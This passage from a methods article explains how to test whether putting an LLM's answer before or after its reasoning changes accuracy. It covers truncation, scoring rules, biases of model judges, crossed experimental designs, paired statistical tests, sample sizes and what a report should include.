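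Hua and colleagues didn't rescore those formats, and they tested models tuned to follow instructions, whereas many of the earlier models had only learned to continue text. But they also reran an older chat model, Llama-2-7B, and its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 with the judge, so the steadiness of newer models can't explain the whole result. Scoring probably accounts for much of the reported sensitivity in instruction-tuned models, but how much it accounts for in the others is still unknown.

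Neither study varied the order of answer and reasoning, so this dispute gives little reason to doubt that models do much worse on arithmetic when they answer first. Sin and colleagues could read nearly all the answers from their open-weight models, and those models still did badly.

### Replies that run out of room

A token limit can lower the accuracy score of a reasoning-first template by cutting off replies before they reach the answer. An answer-first reply that reaches the limit loses only part of its explanation, so its accuracy score doesn't change. Suppose a model with unlimited space would score 80% when reasoning first and 75% when answering first. If the limit cuts off a representative tenth of the reasoning-first replies before the answer, that score falls to 72%, and answering first wrongly appears more accurate.

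Excluding truncated replies isn't a good remedy. The longest replies often belong to the hardest questions, so excluding them would make the test easier only for the reasoning-first template. Counting unreadable replies may not reveal truncation, because a program can extract an intermediate result from an unfinished reply and record it as the answer.

To check whether the output limit cut off replies, researchers can record why each reply ended, then raise the limit for both templates until almost no replies reach it. Raising the limit removed most of the loss that Fan measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a long data format. Researchers should check both templates because even an answer-first reply can lose its answer if hidden reasoning counts towards the same limit.

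Some studies restrict length on purpose. *SLMJury* limits judges to either 10 tokens or 8,192, and the smaller limit leaves room for little more than a one-word verdict. Comparing the two settings therefore measures the effect of space to reason, not of order.

### Replies that don't follow the template

Models often reason before answering even when the prompt tells them not to, as Lei and colleagues found on open-ended questions. Suppose that a share $n$ of answer-first replies do this and are as accurate as ordinary reasoning-first ones. If $\Delta$ is the true gap between the orders, the experiment will measure

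$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-n)\,\Delta$$

A true gap of 40 points would look like 28 if 30% of the replies ignored the instruction.

The main comparison should still include replies that break the ordering rule, counted under the template that the model received. It then measures the effect of using the template, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Removing these replies could bias the result, because a model may be more likely to break the rule on questions it can't answer at once. To measure the effect of the order itself, researchers can force the reply to open with an answer, although this may change the model's behavior in other ways.

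It also helps to report compliance with the required format separately from readability, as Mikhailov and colleagues do for their judges. A reply can break the format and still contain an answer the program can read, and a table that lists only unreadable replies would omit such a reply.

Other replies give two different answers, like the one from Claude that began "Short answer: Walk" and ended by recommending the car. A test of output order should score the answer in the position the template specifies, which is the first answer under an answer-first template and the last under a reasoning-first one. Claude's reply would then be scored as wrong, because the answer it gave before reasoning was wrong. Someone choosing a template for a product may care more about what a reader would conclude from the whole reply, and can report that as a second score.

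Researchers have to decide before they see the results whether to score the first or the last answer in a reply that gives more than one. If 8% of replies contain one right answer and one wrong one, switching from the first answer to the last can change a template's score by up to 8 points. That is larger than most of the differences between orders on tasks other than arithmetic, so someone who chose the rule afterwards could create an effect or remove one. Reporting how many replies contain conflicting answers lets readers see how much depends on the rule.

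### Judges that favour length and plausible explanations

Relevance and overall quality have no answer key, so researchers often use a model to grade them. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, ten of the twelve model judges favoured longer replies more often than people did. The judges also tended to favour the reply shown first and replies from their own model family. If one template produces longer replies, a judge may therefore rate those replies higher only because of their length.

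An explanation can also make a judge accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that read both images and text. They rejected wrong answers 12.7 points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had about the same effect, at 12.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected wrong answers more often when they saw an explanation.

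Length alone can't account for this. When a plausible explanation was added to answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" on their own, the judge accepted 36–39% of them, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer.

This bias would be worst in a comparison of answer-only replies with explained ones. Answer-first and reasoning-first replies both include an explanation, so much of the bias may cancel out. It would not cancel if judges are more lenient when they read the explanation before the answer, which is possible but untested here.

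For questions with a known answer, the simplest precaution is to show the judge only the extracted answer and the correct one. Hua and colleagues left the explanation in and told the judge to ignore it, but removing it is safer. To grade relevance, the judge has to read the whole reply, so researchers can instead show it each pair of replies in both orders, compare replies of similar length, and have people grade a sample from each template. If the judge scores replies from only one template higher than people do, part of the gap between templates comes from the judge.

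Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that judges trained on similar data may agree for the same wrong reason.

### Does it matter whether the judge scores first?

When a language model judges text, its score may depend on whether it writes the score or the reasons first. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate summaries and conversational replies on eight qualities, such as coherence and fluency, and correlated its ratings with human ones. Averaged over the eight qualities, the correlations are as follows.

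| What ChatGPT had to write | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| A score only | 0.39 |
| A free reply | 0.49 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.52 |
| An analysis, then a score | 0.56 |

The free replies mostly contained just a number, so much of the improvement came without written reasons. Asking for an explanation after the score also helped. Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model has to explain its rating afterward, it gives one that is easier to defend. Sin and colleagues later found a similar effect on ordinary questions.

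Putting the analysis first gave a higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better. Their second measure, a rank correlation, doesn't help to show which order is better. For the conversations, its values are identical in the two orders on all four qualities, although the main measure differs each time, so one row is probably a copying mistake.

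Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, found that the order can also shift the scores. Four GPT models rated 25 sets of dialogues from 1 to 10, where 10 meant severe problems. The older of two GPT-4 versions averaged 3.26 when it wrote the score first and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. The newer version's average hardly changed, from 7.69 with the score first to 7.54 with the reasons first. The study had no human ratings for comparison, so the harsher scores weren't necessarily better. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation*, report the same effect, but the two papers share much of their text, so they aren't independent evidence.

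Newer tests don't favour putting the reasons first. In *HPSS*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on one of Chiang and Lee's datasets and found that adding an explanation before or after the score made a negligible difference. Mikhailov and colleagues found that verdicts that followed a rationale didn't consistently agree with people more than verdicts alone did. The judges could also write rationales that supported their verdicts well even when people disagreed with those verdicts.

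None of these tests shows that one order is better for judges in general, so the best way to choose is to use a small set of human ratings. When comparing templates, using the same judging prompt for every reply matters more, because a 2-point shift would then affect both templates and mostly cancel out. Regrading a sample with the order of the judge's own output reversed would show whether the shift cancels out.

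### Questions and wordings that favour one side

Easy questions can hide a format effect because they leave little room for improvement. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96% on ARC-Challenge across the 12 templates, so no template could have improved on that by more than 4 points. Very hard questions hide effects too, as in the test with paintings and random strings, where most scores were close to what guessing would give. A short pilot can identify questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

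Contamination, where a model saw the test questions during training, can have a similar result. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out, so it loses little by answering first. If one model remembers the questions and another doesn't, the order will seem to matter only for the second. To check for this, researchers can write new questions, or change the numbers in old ones while keeping the arithmetic about as hard. If accuracy then falls much more under the answer-first template, memory was probably hiding part of the effect.

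A template may also score higher because someone tuned it for the model being tested. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats and found that the format that did better on one model also did better on another in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, there was a 14% probability that one model led by at least 2 points under one format and trailed by at least 2 points under another.

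If a researcher tunes the prompt for one output order much more than the prompt for the other, the difference in effort could easily look like an effect of order. Wen and colleagues searched 12,960 possible combinations of settings for judging prompts, including the scoring scale and the position of the explanation. Scores from the prompts they found correlated with human ratings 29% better, in relative terms, than scores from a widely used standard prompt.

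Both templates should therefore get the same number of attempts at improvement, using questions that don't appear in the final test. Wen and colleagues tuned on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Reporting the range of scores across several wordings of each template also helps, because an advantage that disappears when the wording changes slightly probably doesn't come from the order.

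## How can a format effect be separated from a difference between models?

Separating a format effect from a difference between models requires a crossed design, in which every model answers every question under every format. If each model answers under only one format, a gap between their scores could come from the models, the formats or both, and asking more questions won't show which.

### A comparison that favours the wrong model

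Suppose that two models answer questions about documents under an answer-first and an evidence-first template, with these invented scores.

| | Answer-first | Evidence-first | Average | Gain from evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 75% | 10 points |
| Model B | 78% | 79% | 78.5% | 1 point |

If a team tests model A only with the evidence-first template and model B only with the answer-first template, A will score 80% and B 78%, so A will look 2 points better. But averaged over both templates, B scores 3.5 points higher.

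Let $M$ be A's average lead over B when both use the same format, and $F$ the average gain from putting the evidence first:

$$M = \frac{(70-78)+(80-79)}{2} = -3.5 \qquad F = \frac{(80-70)+(79-78)}{2} = 5.5$$

The mismatched comparison measures the model gap plus the format effect, $M + F$, which is −3.5 + 5.5 = 2. If the team had swapped the templates, it would have measured $M - F$, and B would have appeared to lead by 9 points. A larger test would make either result more precise, but it would not separate the format effect from the model gap.

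The format effect of 5.5 points describes neither model well, because A gains 10 points and B gains 1. The difference between these gains is the interaction:

$$(80-70)-(79-78) = 9$$

This interaction is large enough to change which model scores higher. B leads by 8 points when both answer first, and A leads by 1 when both quote first. A developer who can choose the best template for each model would compare 80% with 79%, and B's average lead wouldn't matter.

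Some interactions appear only because percentages have a ceiling. A model that goes from 50% to 60% correct multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and so does one that goes from 90% to 93.1%. The gains are 10 and 3.1 points, but they may reflect the same underlying improvement. In the invented example, the odds rise by 71% for A and 6% for B, so the interaction appears in odds as well as in percentage points.

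### A statistical model of the design

Let $Y_{imfwr}$ be the score on question $i$ when model $m$ answers under format $f$, with wording $w$ of that format, on repeat $r$. A simple model of the crossed design is

$$Y_{imfwr} = \mu + \lambda_m + \beta_f + (\lambda\beta)_{mf} + \alpha_i + \phi_{w(f)} + \epsilon_{imfwr}$$

- $\mu$ is the overall average.
- $\lambda_m$ is how much better or worse the model does than average.
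- $\beta_f$ is the effect of the format.
- $(\lambda\beta)_{mf}$ is the model-by-format interaction.
- $\alpha_i$ is how easy the question is.
- $\phi_{w(f)}$ is the effect of one particular wording of the format.
- $\epsilon_{imfwr}$ is whatever is left, including the change from one repeat to the next.

A full analysis would add more interactions, since a format can help on some questions and hurt on others, and a wording can suit one language model better than another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a statistical model of this kind. It treats questions and wordings as random, meaning they are samples from a larger set to which the result should apply. It treats language models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and want to know about those specific models.

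The format should also stay fixed. Messing advises against treating a change of output format, or a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning, as just another rewording, because it may alter how a program extracts the answer or even what the test measures.

Published analyses differ on these choices. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) looks for prompts that improve recommendations regardless of the model. It estimates one effect for each prompt and adjusts for each model's overall level, but includes no interaction between prompt and model. Applied to the invented scores, that approach would give a gain of 5.5 points without showing that nearly all of it comes from A. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search models, includes an interaction between the model and the factor that the study varies.

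*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a prompt that imitates retrieval as a sample of the strategies people commonly use. It finds that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, explains little of the variance. But an effect that explains little of the variance can still be a useful gain in accuracy. In the invented example, the 5.5-point format effect explains only about 0.4% of the variance in single right-or-wrong answers, because most of that variance comes from differences between questions and from chance.

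For right-or-wrong answers, a linear model can also predict scores above 100%. Generalized linear mixed models avoid this, usually by working with the odds of a correct answer. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. They often gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions. The report also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that evidence-first templates help with questions about contracts is about the wider population, so its margin of error has to allow for the choice of questions.

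### One lucky wording

The same format can be worded in different ways. For example, "State the answer, then explain it" and "Begin with your conclusion and justify it afterwards" are both answer-first. An experiment that uses only one wording for each format measures the sum of the format effect and the wording effect, $\beta_f + \phi_{w(f)}$. It can't separate the two, just as the mismatched test couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the format.

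More questions don't solve this problem. If the experiment uses $N$ questions and $V$ independently written wordings of each format, the variance of the measured gap between two formats is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_\phi^2}{V}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the gap from question to question and $\sigma_\phi^2$ is the variance between wordings. Suppose that wordings of the same format typically differ from their average by 3 points. With one wording of each format, the second term alone gives a standard error of 4.2 points, even with a million questions. Five wordings reduce it to 1.9 points and ten to 1.3. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank while the error from the wording stayed.

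In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued for testing many wordings of task instructions. They collected about 5,000 rewordings and ran 6.5 million tests on 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had a model rewrite the instructions and checked the results by hand, which left about 175 to 240 valid versions per task. The wording made a significant difference on 21 of those 25 tasks.

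On 15 tasks, they also found two wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Chance may explain some of these reversals, since 200 wordings form nearly 20,000 pairs and each score came from only 100 questions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" gave stronger evidence that wording can distort a comparison. The change lowered the average score of Flan-T5-Large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. A researcher who had used only one of these words could have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

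Those models are now old, and many of the scores came from exact text matching, so scoring errors may explain part of the variation. Wording seems to matter less in Messing's more recent test, where accuracy on MMLU exam questions ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But that 1.4-point spread is about as large as some of the gaps between output orders on tasks other than arithmetic.

Researchers can remove some of this variation by writing the wordings in matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair have the same task description, tone and length, and differ only in the clause that sets the order. Anything the two prompts share then affects both scores, and each pair gives its own estimate of the format effect. Here are two invented sets of estimates, in points:

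| | Six matched pairs | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady effect | 6, 4, 7, 5, 3, 5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Unsteady effect | −3, 13, 4, 9, 1, 6 | 5 | 2.3 |

The two sets have the same average, but only the steady set shows that the format itself helps. In the unsteady set, a researcher who had only one pair could have reported anything from a 3-point loss to a 13-point gain.

### Which score to take from many wordings

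Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the best way to summarize a model's accuracy across prompt wordings depends on who will use the result. They recommend the average for someone who wants to know how robust a model is, and the maximum for a developer who will tune one prompt and keep it. The two measures can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the best maximum, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

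For comparing formats, the average across wordings is usually better than the maximum. The maximum tends to rise with the number of wordings tried, so it favours whichever format was tested with more of them.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends three measures of how well a model answers each question across different wordings: strict accuracy, expected accuracy, and accuracy under any wording. A model that answers a question correctly under four wordings out of five scores 0, 0.8 and 1 on these measures, respectively. Two formats could have the same expected accuracy while one is far more consistent, which matters if users will phrase the instructions themselves.

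*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) also starts from the probability of success on each question across its wordings. It describes other researchers' methods for estimating how accuracy is distributed across templates without running every template in full, and for finding how many prompts a stable estimate needs.

Researchers should also repeat each prompt, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Without repeats, that variation looks like an effect of the wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore calls its estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses partial pooling, which pulls averages based on few replies towards the overall average so that a fluke counts for less.

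### Conditions that isolate the order

An answer-only prompt and a reasoning-first prompt differ in more than order. Five conditions can separate the effects of the request for reasons, the extra text and the position of that text. The accuracy figures below are invented examples for a model that does no hidden thinking.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 40% |
| Answer, then reasons | 42% |
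| Reasons, then answer | 75% |
| Answer, reasons, answer again | 42% for the opening answer, 70% for the final one |
| Filler as long as the reasons, then answer | 41% |

Each comparison then answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it identifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer, then reasons" minus "answer only" | The effect of asking for reasons | 2 points |
| "Reasons, then answer" minus "answer, then reasons" | The effect of order | 33 points |
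| Final answer minus opening answer in the same reply | How far the reasoning corrects an answer already given | 28 points |
| "Reasons, then answer" minus the final answer of the three-part reply | The cost of committing to an answer early | 5 points |
| "Filler, then answer" minus "answer only" | The effect of extra tokens with no useful content | 1 point |
| "Reasons, then answer" minus "filler, then answer" | The effect of what the reasons contain | 34 points |

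The usual test of chain-of-thought prompting compares "reasons, then answer" with "answer only". Here that comparison would show a difference of 35 points, 33 of which come from the order. On questions that need no calculation, the request for reasons could easily account for a larger share, because Sin and colleagues found that it can raise accuracy slightly by itself.

The three-part reply would have clarified the results of Qian and colleagues, whose template asked for the answer both before and after the reasoning. Scoring both answers would show whether giving the first one helped the reasoning that followed, hindered it, or had no effect.

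The filler condition is the hardest to get right. Wei and colleagues used dots in 2022. A closer match would insert, for each question, as many filler tokens as the same model used for its reasons. The model may have seen nothing like this filler in training, so a low score could come from the unfamiliar text. Comparing two kinds of filler, such as dots and a neutral passage, would give some idea of how much that matters.

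The experiment can test quoted evidence if quotations replace the reasons and an equally long quotation from an unrelated part of the document replaces the filler. An irrelevant quotation might mislead the model, so the experiment also needs a neutral filler.

Running all five conditions with thinking on and off gives ten conditions. The quantity to measure is how much thinking changes the effect of order. If that effect is 33 points with thinking off and 1 point with thinking on, the interaction is 32 points, and the average of 17 is far from the effect in either setting. If a model can't switch its thinking off, comparing it with a different model that doesn't think would again mix the effect of the setting with the difference between models.

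Testing two models with five conditions, two thinking settings, five wordings, 500 questions and three repeats requires 150,000 replies. Researchers can reduce this number by giving each question only one or two of the wordings, in rotation, as long as the question gets the same matched pair under both orders. They can also run the filler and three-part conditions on a subset.

A small pilot shows which parts of a design are worth spending money on. In one of Messing's applications, models judged the safety of other models' replies. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The choice of judge mattered far more than the prompt wording in this application, but the reverse could easily be true for another task.

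### Comparing the same questions

Because both templates get the same questions, the analysis can compare them question by question. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one template gets right and the other gets wrong. If $b$ questions are right only under the new template and $c$ only under the old one, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose an evidence-first template gets 20 more questions right out of 500 than an answer-first one. That 4-point gain could come from 20 answers changing from wrong to right, or from many more answers changing in both directions. If the template made no difference, the changed answers should split about evenly between wrong to right and right to wrong. McNemar's test checks for an uneven split, and a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

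| Right only evidence-first | Right only answer-first | McNemar statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 8.0 | 0.005 | 1.3 to 6.7 points |
| 110 | 90 | 2.0 | 0.16 | −1.5 to 9.5 points |

A net gain of 20 answers is good evidence of a real improvement if 35 answers changed for the better and 15 for the worse, but chance could easily account for it if the split was 110 to 90, because so many answers changed in both directions.

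An unpaired test uses only the two totals, so if they were 70% and 74%, it would give a statistic of about 2.0 in both cases and miss the effect in the first row. Pairing helps when the two templates tend to succeed on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how much pairing reduces the variance of the measured gap. When the two sets of scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves that variance, though an arithmetic slip in the paper's example puts the reduction at a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could.

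To test whether a format affects two models differently (an interaction), researchers can subtract model B's gain from model A's on each question and test whether the average difference is zero. Finding that the format has a significant effect on A but not on B isn't enough. If A gains 4 points with a standard error of 1.4 and B gains 2.5 with a standard error of 1.5, only A's gain is significant. But the gains differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 2 if the errors are independent, so the models may well respond alike.

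Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many questions as detecting an average effect of the same size. If two models' gains each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the average gain has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between the gains has a standard error of 2.8 points.

### Repeats, clusters and sample size

Repeated replies to one question aren't independent evidence. Suppose researchers run the 110-to-90 experiment four times and get the same answer to each question every time. Counting all the replies separately gives 440 against 360, and the McNemar statistic rises from 2.0 to 8.0 even though the repeats add no new evidence.

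The remedy is to average over the repeats and wordings first, so that each question contributes a single difference $d_i$ between the formats. The standard error of the average difference is then $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences and $n$ is the number of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead draws random samples of whole questions, with all their replies, and measures how much the result varies. Neither method accounts for the choice of wordings, which requires the mixed model, or at least a check of how much the effect varies from one matched pair to the next.

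An experiment on quoted evidence often asks several questions about one contract or report, so it should also group questions by document when calculating standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with grouping by passage and 0.44 without it. The *evalci* (2026) software handles pairing, grouping and corrections for multiple testing.

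For the number of questions, Miller gives

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference from question to question. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between repeats, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of repeats. The $z$ terms add up to 2.8 for a 5% test that detects a real effect 80% of the time. Miller wrote the formula for two models, but it also applies to two templates. With no variation between repeats and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

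When each question gets one reply per template, the share of answers that change between templates is enough to estimate roughly how many questions a test needs. Detecting a 4-point gain takes about 480 questions if 10% of the answers change and about 1,950 if 40% change (the first two rows of the McNemar table). Gains outside arithmetic are typically a few points, and many experiments on output order are too small to detect them.

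Sampling more replies to each question reduces the variance, but each additional reply helps less than the one before. In one of Miller's examples, a second reply to each question cuts the variance by a third, four replies cut it by half, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. With 198 questions and $\omega^2$ again at 1/9, increasing the replies per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

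Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its tokens, just to avoid running each question several times. This changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between repeats into variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. Miller also suggests reading the probability of the answer directly instead of sampling replies. That works for an answer-first template but not for one that has the model reason first, so using it here would mean scoring the two formats by different methods.

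### Many tests, and plans made in advance

Ten models and six tasks make 60 tests of a format effect. If format made no difference anywhere, about three would still be significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding, while the Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Naming one main comparison before the experiment and labeling the rest as exploratory also helps.

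Choosing a winner after seeing the scores causes the same problem, even when no list of tests is reported. For four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues compared the original instructions with the best rewording they could find, and 26 of 40 differences were significant under McNemar's test. But they apparently used the same questions to pick the best of the last ten rewordings and to score it, so some of the winners probably came out best by chance.

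*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register their plan before they run an evaluation. Medicine and psychology adopted this practice to stop researchers from reporting only the analyses that worked. Under the proposal, evaluators can still change the plan if they report what they changed and why.

The plan for a test of output order should specify the wordings, the main comparison, the number of questions, the token limit, and how to score unreadable replies and replies with two answers.

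A plan also lets researchers support a claim that order doesn't matter. They can set bounds in advance, say 2 points either way, and conclude that the formats are equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls inside them. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because the interval can still include a large effect. In the 110-to-90 case, it runs from a small loss to a gain of more than 9 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines such equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Researchers studying templates can do the same by running one template twice. If the analysis finds a "format effect" between the two runs, the analysis is flawed.

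Whether to tune the templates depends on the purpose of the test. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends holding prompts and settings constant to test whether a prompt works better for a given model, and tuning them to find out what a model can do at its best. The scoring should be the same in either case. *Best Practice* suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A 1,000-question benchmark would leave only 200 to 300 questions for the final test, too few to detect most small format effects.

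### A crossed experiment on model judges

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran one of the larger crossed experiments, using ten reasoning models as judges of other text. For ratings of sentiment and toxicity, they combined the models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, in 120 designs. For judging whether answers to 600 hard questions were correct, they combined the models with the same three levels of detail and two levels of reasoning effort, in 60 designs. They ran every design on every item. They didn't vary the order of answer and reasons, so the study is useful here for its method.

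In the second task, the judges averaged 96.5% accuracy with every prompt, but their errors differed much more. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one.

| What varied | Average difference in accuracy | Average difference in leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2 points | 23.2 points |
| Prompt detail | 0.4 points | 18.1 points |
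| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.3 points |

Model identity made the largest difference, but prompt detail still lowered leniency from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Out of 12,000 verdicts at each level of detail, wrongly accepted answers fell from about 330 to 249, and wrongly rejected ones rose from about 76 to 226. Accuracy barely moved because the two changes partly cancelled out.

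Two of the judges reproduce the invented example on a smaller scale.

| Judge | Accuracy, shortest prompt | Accuracy, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.2% | 96.7% |

The interaction is 4.9 points, and it reverses the ranking of Claude and DeepSeek. Claude is ahead by about half a point on average, but a study that gave DeepSeek the shortest prompt and Claude the longest would have put DeepSeek ahead by 1.4 points. Rankings were just as unstable in the rating tasks, where GLM-5.3 came first among the ten models in four toxicity designs and ninth in two others.

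Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that model identity is the dominant source of variance in both tasks. That holds for the classification task and for sentiment, but for toxicity, changing the scale shifted the average rating more than changing the model did (0.19 versus 0.15 points on a seven-point scale). Most of that 0.19-point shift came from a scale running from −3 to 3. Without it, changing the scale shifted ratings by only 0.07 points.

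A crossed design can't separate things that always change together. The longest judging prompt added both detail and a rule to reject any answer whose reasoning contains a critical error, even if the final answer looks right. That rule would lower leniency in a prompt of any length. Each level of detail also had only one wording, so the 28.9-point fall can't be attributed to detail in general. Rewriting each prompt several ways, with the same definition of a correct answer in all of them, would show how much of the fall remains.

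The error counts also imply that each design produced one verdict per item, so there is no direct measure of how often a judge's verdict would change on a second run. Changing the prompt detail switched 2.5% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning effort, which had almost no effect on accuracy or leniency, switched 2.0%. Many of the switches attributed to the prompt may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation is a less likely explanation for the fall in leniency, which occurred in nine of the ten models.

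### What to report

A report on a format comparison should include:

1. The exact model versions, provider, dates, temperature, thinking setting and token limit.
2. The full text of every template and wording, and how much tuning each format received.
3. Accuracy for every combination of model and format, with the number of questions.
4. The format effect for each model and the interaction between them, with intervals.
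5. The format effect for each wording or matched pair, not only the average.
6. The number of answers that changed in each direction.
7. The number of repeats, and whether the analysis grouped replies by question or document.
8. The share of replies in each condition that were unreadable, cut off, in the wrong order or self-contradictory.
9. The main comparison chosen in advance, every other test run, the correction used, and any departures from the plan.
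10. The complete replies and the scoring code, so that others can score them differently.
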